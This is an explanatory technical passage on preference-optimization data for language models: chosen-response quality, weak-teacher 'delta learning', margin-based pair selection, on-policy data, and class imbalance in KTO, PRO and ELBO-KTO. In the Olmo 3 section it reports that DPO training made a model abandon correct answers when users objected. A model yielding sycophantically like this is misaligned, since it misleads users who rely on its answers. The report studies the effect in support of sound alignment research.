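In this experiment, better chosen responses also widened the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. In two comparisons, they kept the gap about the same and raised the chosen responses' average reward score by 2.2 and 3.0 points. AlpacaEval win rates rose by 8.7 and 7.1 points. In two others, they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by 1.6 and 3.2 points, and win rates rose by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. On GSM8K, better chosen responses raised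 scores by 0.7 and 2.8 points, while wider gaps did not help.

This is good evidence that the chosen side mattered more in that setting. But "quality" here means one reward model's score, and AlpacaEval's judge may reward some of the same traits, which would make the effect look larger on AlpacaEval than elsewhere.

### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives evidence that the quality of the chosen responses does not cap the quality of the trained model. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. The larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with supervised fine-tuning and rose to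 64.5 with DPO.

A controlled experiment measured how training changed the number of sections with bold headings in a response, which a program can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections lowered the count to 4.4. DPO with three-section responses chosen over two-section ones raised it to 81.1, and the model began turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three sections left it at 6.1. The model had learned to add sections, and it added far more than any response in the data contained. The same behaviour would be harmful if chosen and rejected responses differed in a way that nobody intended the model to learn.

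The researchers then tested pairs of responses that differed in general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so no chosen response was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. In the controls, the score fell to 62.7 after supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses and to 63.2 after DPO with the labels reversed. The gain is small, but the controls support the explanation.

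A proof for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, shows how this can happen. Training moves the student's weights towards those of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the ideal weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. With enough dimensions and a suitable number of steps, the student very probably improves if

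$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. A student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ can learn from teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 as long as $s$ is below 0.09. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles to one another, so $s$ is usually small. The argument is weaker for language models, whose errors may well be related.

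### The recipe and where it saturates

To test the idea at scale, the researchers took the 271,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3, a strong open model. The original recipe used GPT-4o to score responses from large models, which cost about $10,000. The researchers instead generated every chosen response with one small model and every rejected response with a smaller model from the same family.

| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
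|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The best version performed as well as the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. Model size was a fair substitute for a judge. Ranking responses by model size gave the same preference as GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with it and 54.8 with its original preference data.

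The teachers were weak only on average. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.5 overall, about the same as the student, but 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student scored 31.2. The student may therefore have improved to 42.6 on MATH simply by learning from a better teacher. The Llama result on GSM8K is better evidence that a student can improve without a stronger teacher, because the student went from 76.0 to 81.5 after training on a teacher that scored 75.7.

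The researchers also built a dataset from each of the 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the gap between GPT-4o's quality scores for the chosen and rejected responses, but levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the student's own, after which the returns shrank quickly. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model, although the student had already been extensively fine-tuned on strong data.

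Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. Both took chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell during these runs. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

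### Adoption in Olmo 3, and unintended lessons

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used the method for part of its data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a first attempt to update an older dataset, using responses from better models, brought no improvement. The developers then paid more attention to the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and combined pairs from the size rule with pairs picked by a GPT judge. The two kinds of data improved different skills, and the paper describes the gains as complementary. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the mixture as 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B, 125,000 judged pairs from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Olmo 3 shows that labelling by model size is useful, but it does not test whether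 weak teachers are enough, because the teacher had 32 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion.

Blank and colleagues found that training on the same pairs unintentionally made the model more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the switching rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO. Training on only the pairs labelled by size gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. Yet the data contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 11 conversations had a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses complied with a reasonable request.

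When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the density ratio, the ratio between the two models' probabilities. That ratio reflects every difference between the models. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student became more likely to give in too. Across 15 students trained with different teachers from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the rejected responses accounted for much of the effect.

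Differences in style can also mislead a student. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the use of headings. If the chosen model uses it with frequency $p_c$ and the rejected model with frequency $p_r$, a classifier that looks at nothing else identifies the chosen response with accuracy

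$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones have headings, a classifier that looks only at headings can tell the two apart with 75% accuracy, given equal numbers of each. More data of the same kind will not lower that accuracy. If the responses come from many models, and each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, such differences between chosen and rejected responses tend to cancel.

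Curci and colleagues made new versions of an OLMo 2 preference dataset, each with responses from a single pair of models, and trained six student models on them. When Qwen3-4B's responses were chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's were rejected, half of the students got worse. The others stayed level or gained much less than they did with the original data, which was built with many models and a judge. The original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by an average of 0.14. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the benefit for most students, so the missing judge was only part of the problem.

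These results conflict with the success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Student size does not explain the conflict, since Curci and colleagues also trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. For now, using a single pair of models looks like a method that takes few resources and can work very well or fail, depending on how else the two models differ.

### How far the two claims agree

Both sets of experiments suggest that rejected responses need to be clearly worse than the chosen ones, but that making them even worse does not help much beyond a certain point. Pan and colleagues find this when they hold the chosen responses fixed, and it appears as a plateau in the Qwen experiments.

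The density ratio is also consistent with gains from weak teachers. Suppose an excellent answer makes up 2% of the chosen responses, which come from one teacher, and 0.5% of the rejected responses, which come from a weaker one. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would push the student towards giving that answer 2% of the time. But the ratio is 4, so at $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's optimum multiplies the answer's reference probability by $4^{10}$, or about a million, before rescaling. An answer that is rare among both chosen and rejected responses can therefore become common, if it appears often enough for the model to learn the ratio. The weak-teacher experiments are evidence against Pan and colleagues' view that it is unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones, and their own formula does not imply that limit.

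The studies still disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen responses that are already better than the student's. Pan and colleagues find large gains, while the Qwen experiments find small ones. The results are hard to compare because one study defines quality by a reward model's ranking within each prompt and the other by which model wrote the response. Developers who can get better chosen responses still have good reason to use them, but a clear gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses may provide most of the benefit without them.

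### Large gaps and small margins

An average gap says little about which individual pairs to keep. Some researchers advise keeping pairs with a large gap between the scores that an external reward model gives the two responses, because the labels are then more reliable. Others advise keeping pairs with a small margin, where the model being trained does not yet favour either response. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, show that the two rules can rate the same pair in opposite ways, and they combine them in a score called alignment potential:

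$$M_{\mathrm{AP}} = |\Delta r| - |m|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and $m$ is the margin. The size of $\Delta r$ represents how far apart the model should place the two responses, and the size of $m$ represents how far apart it already places them. A pair scores highly when the responses clearly differ in quality but the model barely distinguishes them. A pair with a large score gap and an equally large margin scores low because the model has already learned it.

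The second pair of absolute-value bars protects against wrong labels. In one example, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the language model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Without the bars, the score would be 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the mislabelled preference pair would look very valuable. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

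DPO's implicit reward is zero for every response before training, so Huang and colleagues measured the margin with the implicit reward of SimPO, a related loss that uses a response's average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. They selected the best 40% of pairs, about 24,000, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Training on these pairs with SimPO beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval and by 4.7 and 7.1 on Arena-Hard. Selecting by score gap alone or margin alone also helped, but less.

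The benefit depends on the loss. In a further test, the models wrote new prompts and responses, and Huang and colleagues added the 10,000 best pairs to an initial set. Llama trained with SimPO scored 43.8 on AlpacaEval with these additions, compared with 35.8 when 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts were added instead. With DPO, the scores were 42.8 and 42.7.

About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback are near-ties, with ratings less than one point apart. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided the dataset into three groups by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. AlpacaEval win rates were highest for the model trained on the largest gaps and lowest for the one trained on the smallest. Some of this difference may come from the chosen responses, because a response that wins by a wide margin is also more likely to be good.

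Pang and colleagues keep the near-ties but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest and trains with DPO on those whose ratings differ by at least 0.5. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. They report that MixDPO beat DPO and several variants on three benchmarks scored by language models. Supervised fine-tuning ignores the rejected responses, so the result suggests that the chosen responses in near-ties are useful and that training against the rejected ones is harmful. This is consistent with likelihood displacement, where lowering the probability of one of two similar responses also lowers the probability of the other.

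### Pairs on which the model is confidently wrong

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, which makes the labels more reliable. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, select training pairs in this setting by a quantity they call gradient utility. If $m$ is a pair's margin and $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's confidence in the correct ordering, then

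$$\mathrm{GU} = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator is the square of the loss's slope with respect to the margin, which measures how strongly the pair corrects the model. The denominator contains the curvature, which measures how quickly that slope changes and so how unstable the update may be. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Without it, the utility is 9 when $p = 0.1$, 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 when $p = 0.9$. The utility is highest for what Wu and colleagues call stable confident errors.

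Curvature does not change the order when whole pairs are ranked. Without $\epsilon$, the formula simplifies to $(1-p)/p$, which equals $e^{-m}$ and always falls as the margin rises. The same is true with $\epsilon$ included, so ranking pairs by this quantity orders them from the smallest margin to the largest. Curvature can affect the order in SAGE, the selection method that Wu and colleagues built, because SAGE scores the two responses separately, adds the scores and divides by the total length.

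SAGE updates its scores during training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the early and late rankings of 4,134 pairs had a correlation below 0.5, so a subset fixed at the start soon goes out of date. SAGE divides the data into pools that shift from mostly easy pairs towards harder ones, and trains only on the highest-scoring pairs in each pool. Wu and colleagues trained with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), a loss that evaluates each response separately. Pairs in high-curvature regions caused sudden jumps in gradient size in 21% of the steps that used them, compared with 5% for the pairs that SAGE kept.

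| Model | All pairs | Random subset of equal size | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.03 | 35.43 | 37.46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.00 | 43.90 | 47.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.64 | 54.01 | 59.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.83 | 69.99 | 71.80 |

These are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, almost three-quarters of the gain over training on all pairs comes from two competitions with 70 problems in total, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The evidence is firmer for the small model, which averaged 37.3 with SAGE and 36.1 with all pairs over five training runs.

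SAGE prioritizes pairs in which the model being trained strongly prefers the rejected response, while alignment potential scores them lower. The reliability of the labels can explain the difference. Strong disagreement with a reward model's label may mean that the label is wrong. But if the chosen solution reaches the correct answer and the rejected one does not, the model being trained has probably made a mistake worth correcting.

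### The model's own responses or borrowed ones

Preference datasets often include rejected responses written by other models. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues argued that preference training should use a model's own responses, even mediocre ones. Guo and colleagues found that DPO on a fixed dataset soon stopped improving. Xu and colleagues found that a mismatch between the data and the model hurt DPO more than PPO.

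Later tests mostly agree, but they do not all measure the same thing. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) trained a model to summarize posts over five rounds, sampling two new responses per prompt in each round and labelling them by reward score. This gave much better results than running five epochs of DPO on the first round's pairs, which stalled early and got worse after the first epoch. Because the model had written those fixed pairs itself, the experiment shows the effect of training on outdated responses, not on responses from other sources.

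*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, tests preference pairs borrowed from another model. The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own responses, then repeated the training with responses from a 3-billion-parameter Aya model. EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own responses. With the borrowed ones, it gained at most 1.7 points and often stayed level or slipped slightly, although DPO still did better than supervised fine-tuning on the same borrowed data. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality. Because the experiment replaced the chosen and rejected responses together, it does not show how much of the gap came from the rejected ones.

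One reason to expect trouble from borrowed rejected responses is that they are less likely under the model than its own, and lowering the probability of unlikely responses causes squeezing. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) compared borrowed and on-policy responses to 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every model tested tended to give its own responses the higher probability.

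Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on rejected responses. They mixed on-policy rejected responses into an existing dataset while keeping the average quality of the chosen responses the same. When the chosen responses were good, making 10% of the rejected responses on-policy raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered TruthfulQA from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval gain was only 1.9 points. A share of 20% did no better than 10% in either case. This is encouraging for offline datasets, because sampling a tenth of the rejected responses from the starting model takes little compute.

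Always using the model's own latest response as the rejected one can add little to supervised fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues prove that if the chosen responses stay fixed and the model keeps supplying new rejected ones, DPO with a small $\beta$ is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty. At small $\beta$ every pair has about the same weight, so the updates against the model's own samples cancel out on average. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8, and the two differed by less than a point on the other tests.

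Two responses from the same model can also be too similar. In the refusal experiments described earlier, for example, most on-policy pairs contained two refusals.

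## Unequal numbers of good and bad examples

If chatbot users click thumbs-down ten times for every thumbs-up, a loss averaged over those clicks gets most of its gradient from undesirable examples. Training then mainly lowers the probabilities of undesirable responses and has few examples of responses that should become more likely.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) gives good and bad examples separate weights, so developers can correct for unequal numbers of each. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

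### The KTO value function

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point. From experiments with monetary gambles, Tversky and Kahneman derived a formula for the value $v$ of an outcome $z$ with reference point $z_0$:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{a} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -\lambda\,(z_0 - z)^{a} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

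For the median participant, $a$ was 0.88 and $\lambda$ was 2.25. An exponent $a$ below 1 means the second hundred dollars matter less than the first. A $\lambda$ of 2.25 means losing 100 dollars hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining 100 dollars pleases.

Ethayarajh and colleagues apply the same idea to responses, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of money. The exponent makes training numerically unstable, so they use the logistic function instead. They also replace $\lambda$ with two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable examples and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones:

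$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the example's label. As a constant term in the loss, it keeps the loss from becoming negative and has no effect on the gradient. With both weights at 1, every example starts with a value of 0.5. If a desirable example's implicit reward rises to 1 while the reference point stays at zero, its value rises to 0.73 and its loss falls to 0.27.

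Let $u = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \beta z_0$ be the example's distance from the reference point. A training step raises or lowers the response's log-probability with strength

$$\lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(u)\big(1 - \sigma(u)\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the strength is 0.025 when $u$ is zero and about 0.0045 when $u$ is 3 or −3. KTO therefore makes only small updates on examples that the model has already learned and on those it gets badly wrong. DPO makes large updates on badly misordered pairs, with a strength that approaches its maximum of 0.1. KTO's small updates on the worst errors may limit the harm from some wrong labels, but they may also keep the model from learning examples that are hard but correct.

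Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this design by training a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$, which still gives a large gradient to badly misjudged examples, as DPO does, cut the model's GSM8K score from 53.5 to 42.5. Its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 43.2.

### The reference point and mismatched pairs

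In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, so $\beta z_0$ is the average implicit reward of the trained model's responses. This average is the reference point, and a desirable example counts as a gain only if its implicit reward is higher. If training makes all long answers more likely, including a desirable one, the reference point rises along with that answer's implicit reward, and the example's value hardly changes. To increase that value, training has to raise the desirable answer's implicit reward relative to that of the model's other answers.

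Computing $z_0$ exactly would require new samples from the model, which an offline method avoids. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched pairs instead. In each small batch of $m$ examples, they combine every prompt with the response from the next example, and the last prompt with the first response. A question about boiling eggs might be followed by an answer about income tax. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these combinations, or zero if the average is negative:

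$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

Using the original responses would give a poor estimate because labellers often picked them as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their implicit rewards are unusually high or low. The lower limit of zero biases the estimate upwards but makes it less noisy. All the examples in the batch share one estimate, and training treats it as a constant, so it changes only how strongly each example counts.

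Fixing the reference point at zero lowered the Mistral model's scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Fixing it is safer after supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses, because the estimated reference point then soon approaches zero anyway. Developers can also skip the computation needed to estimate it.

### Setting the two weights

Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

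$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. With both weights at 1, the ratio is 0.1, so the undesirable class starts training with ten times the total influence of the desirable one. If $\lambda_U$ stays at 1, the rule requires $\lambda_D$ to be between 10 and 15. At 10 the two classes start with equal influence, and at 15 the desirable class starts with 1.5 times as much as the undesirable one. Keeping $\lambda_D$ at 1 and setting $\lambda_U$ between 0.067 and 0.1 gives the same balance. The balance is exact only at the start, because each example's influence later depends on its distance from the reference point.

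The range comes from experiments, not from a proof. It slightly favours the desirable class, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suppose that this works because most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones. For tasks where avoiding bad output matters more, such as toxicity prevention, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better, which in the example means a $\lambda_D$ below 10. This is advice rather than a finding, since none of their experiments measured toxicity.

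The best ratio also depends on the data. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on imbalanced samples from HH-RLHF and two other collections of human feedback, whichever class was smaller, while equal influence worked best on imbalanced samples from UltraFeedback. The Mistral experiments, which used balanced UltraFeedback data and kept $\lambda_U$ at 1, show how sensitive the results can be.

| $\lambda_D$ | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
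|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

A weight of 1.33, which is within the recommended range, lowered the BBH score by seven points but slightly raised the score on HumanEval, a coding test. The rule is a good starting point, but a developer still has to tune the weights on the target task.

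When feedback comes as ratings, the developer partly controls the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labelling responses above some threshold desirable and the rest undesirable, and giving more weight to extreme ratings. A higher threshold produces fewer desirable examples, but each is more likely to be good.

### Discarding 90% of the desirable examples

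Most of the KTO experiments split preference pairs into single examples, so KTO might have benefited from the pairs still present in the data. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B on a mixture of three preference datasets and randomly discarded a growing share of the desirable examples. Removing 90%, the most they tried, left one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, so most undesirable examples no longer had a partner. They set $\lambda_U$ to 1 and $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which made the ratio of total desirable weight to total undesirable weight 4 to 3. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against responses from the dataset. Even with 90% of the desirable examples removed, the KTO model beat a model trained with DPO on the full data.

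The result shows that KTO does not need pairs, but DPO was a weak baseline at this scale, where it hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning. KTO also significantly outperformed DPO on Llama-7B when both were applied without supervised fine-tuning first. A KTO model could therefore lose some quality from the missing examples and still outperform DPO.

A second test removed the pairing without creating a large imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations, which cut the data by 72%, and then trained Mistral-7B on it with KTO. The model won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's responses, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These differences are small given that each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points.

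In one comparison, KTO trained without bad examples averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks with $\beta = 0.01$, almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the same responses (29.7), and 31.1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Without bad examples, KTO is thus roughly another form of supervised fine-tuning. Training without good examples is harder to keep stable, although some methods, such as PMPO, can use either class alone.

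### Imbalance in a diffusion language model

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested class imbalance on diffusion language models in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. These models start with a fully masked response and fill in the tokens over several steps, many at a time, rather than writing from left to right. KTO's implicit reward depends on the exact probability of a finished response, which is impractical to compute for these models.

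Jindal and colleagues' method, ELBO-KTO, replaces the log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The method computes this estimate by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model predicts them. The difference between the trained and reference models' estimates replaces the log-ratio in KTO. For the reference point, they use the average of these differences over the batch, because mismatched pairs would require more estimates. Using this average raised win rates by 5.3 to 9.3 points over a reference point of zero.

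LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, beat its starting version in 65.9% of comparisons after training on all of a public set of about 13,500 labelled examples. Further runs removed part of one class at a time and set the weights to equalize the two classes ($\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$). Removing examples of either class lowered the win rate, but despite this weighting, removing desirable examples lowered it far more than removing undesirable ones.

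This does not contradict the Llama result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO on reduced data could still beat DPO, while Jindal and colleagues compared KTO on reduced data with KTO on more data, which better measures how much the missing examples would have helped.

Using a batch average as the reference point may have made the imbalance more harmful, because the average moves towards the rewards of the larger class. The experiments also used batches of only eight examples. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, nearly half of the batches would contain no desirable example. But this problem affects both classes equally, so it cannot explain why desirable examples mattered more.

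### Removing 99% of one class

The most extreme test comes from Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Their method, PRO, starts from a way of splitting the DPO loss. For a pair with margin $m$,

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + D(m) + \log 2$$

The term $-m/2$ pushes the two responses apart with constant strength. The term $D(m)$ is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m)$. It is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction, so it acts as a regularizer. It does not depend on which response the labeller preferred.

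In DPO, the regularizer compares only the two labelled responses, which allows likelihood displacement. PRO also compares each labelled response with all the other responses the model could have written. It treats these as a single response whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. The loss therefore rises if the labelled responses all become less likely. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regularizer.

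Because the regularizer needs no labels, PRO can also learn from single examples. Each response gets a score equal to its label, ½ or −½, minus the average label. With one desirable response and 100 undesirable ones, the scores are 0.99 and −0.0099. The formula therefore reweights the examples automatically, so that the desirable response counts as much as the 100 undesirable ones together.

Guo and colleagues split HH-RLHF into single examples and trained Pythia-6.9B on them after discarding 99% of either the desirable or the undesirable ones. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The model trained with PRO on the full data won 53.37% of comparisons.

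| Method | 1% of desirable examples kept | 1% of undesirable examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.56% | 48.33% |
| PRO, before tuning $\alpha$ | 5.57% | 48.87% |
| PRO, $\alpha = 10$ | 35.24% | 50.64% |
| PRO, $\alpha = 17.5$ | 57.21% | 47.83% |
| PRO, $\alpha = 25$ | 52.02% | 47.94% |

Removing nearly all the undesirable examples did little harm, as in the diffusion experiment. When nearly all the desirable examples were removed, both methods failed at first, and the models produced repeated and meaningless tokens. Squeezing would produce this kind of failure, since training on almost every remaining example lowered a response's probability.

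Increasing $\beta$ by a factor of ten or a hundred did not fix the problem, but increasing $\alpha$ did. The mathematics of PRO suggests why. At the optimum, every response $y$ has to satisfy

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \hat r_\theta(x,y')\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big] = q(y)$$

where $y'$ is another response and $q(y)$ is a fixed number that depends on the response's score and on how often it appears in the data. The bracket always lies between −½ and ½. If $q(y)$ is −3 and $\alpha$ is 2.5, the left side cannot go below −1.25, so there is no optimum, and training can keep reducing the loss by driving the response's probability towards zero. With $\alpha = 10$, the bracket needs to average only −0.3, and training has somewhere to stop. Changing $\beta$ cannot help, because it does not alter the limits of the bracket.

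The 57.21% is higher than the full-data score, but it is not good evidence that discarding desirable examples improves a model, because it is the best result from several values of $\alpha$ and the lead is less than four points. The more important finding is that 1% of the desirable examples can be enough when the regularizer is strong. The table also does not show the best that KTO could do, since KTO has no equivalent of $\alpha$ to tune.

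### Why the results differ, and what reweighting cannot restore

KTO still worked after one experiment removed 90% of the desirable examples, but it failed after another removed 99%. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. HH-RLHF has about 170,000 pairs in the version that Guo and colleagues used, so their reduced dataset had roughly 1,700 desirable examples and 170,000 undesirable ones. To satisfy the weighting rule, $\lambda_D$ would have to be between 100 and 150.

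Such a weight balances the classes on average, but not in each training step. In a batch of 32, the size that Ethayarajh and colleagues used, a ratio of one desirable example to ten undesirable ones gives about three desirable examples, and only 5% of batches have none. At one to a hundred, 73% of batches have none, and those steps only lower probabilities. When a desirable example does appear, it has a hundred times the usual weight, so that step pulls the model strongly towards a single response.

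KTO's value function can make it harder for a desirable response to recover after training steps without desirable examples. If those steps have lowered the response's implicit reward to 3 below the reference point, the push to raise it again is only 18% as strong as at the start. A larger $\lambda_D$ scales the push equally at both points, so it would still fall to 18% of its starting strength.

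The model and dataset may also have contributed. Even on the full HH-RLHF data, with $\beta = 0.1$, Guo and colleagues found that KTO more than doubled Pythia's average response length during training and lowered its win rate by 6.64 points. Llama-7B may be less prone to these problems.

Giving the remaining examples more weight cannot replace the variety of the missing ones. Suppose 40 desirable examples show how to answer tax questions, and all but four are removed. With a weight of 10, the four have as much total influence as the original 40, but the model still trains on only four good answers. It may learn their accidental features, such as a shared opening sentence, instead of what makes a tax answer good. The random error in the average gradient over desirable examples also grows, to about three times as large with a tenth of the examples and ten times as large with a hundredth.

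Discarding desirable examples at random may leave some topics with none. If a topic has ten desirable examples and a developer discards 90% of all desirable examples, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten survives. If the developer discards 99%, the chance is 90%. Giving the remaining desirable examples more weight cannot make up for a topic that has none left.

Real feedback may be harder to rebalance than these experiments suggest. In all of them, the researchers started with balanced data and removed examples at random, so the remaining examples were a representative sample of their class. In real click data, users who press thumbs-up may ask different questions from those who press thumbs-down. Giving more weight to one group's examples would then also give more weight to that group's topics and tastes.

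Removing undesirable examples does less harm than removing desirable ones, partly because of what each kind shows the model. A desirable example gives it a specific answer to move towards, while an undesirable one rules out a single answer among a vast number without showing which of the others are better. Training without undesirable examples is also close to supervised fine-tuning, which is stable.

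### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues developed another loss for single labels, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO). Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

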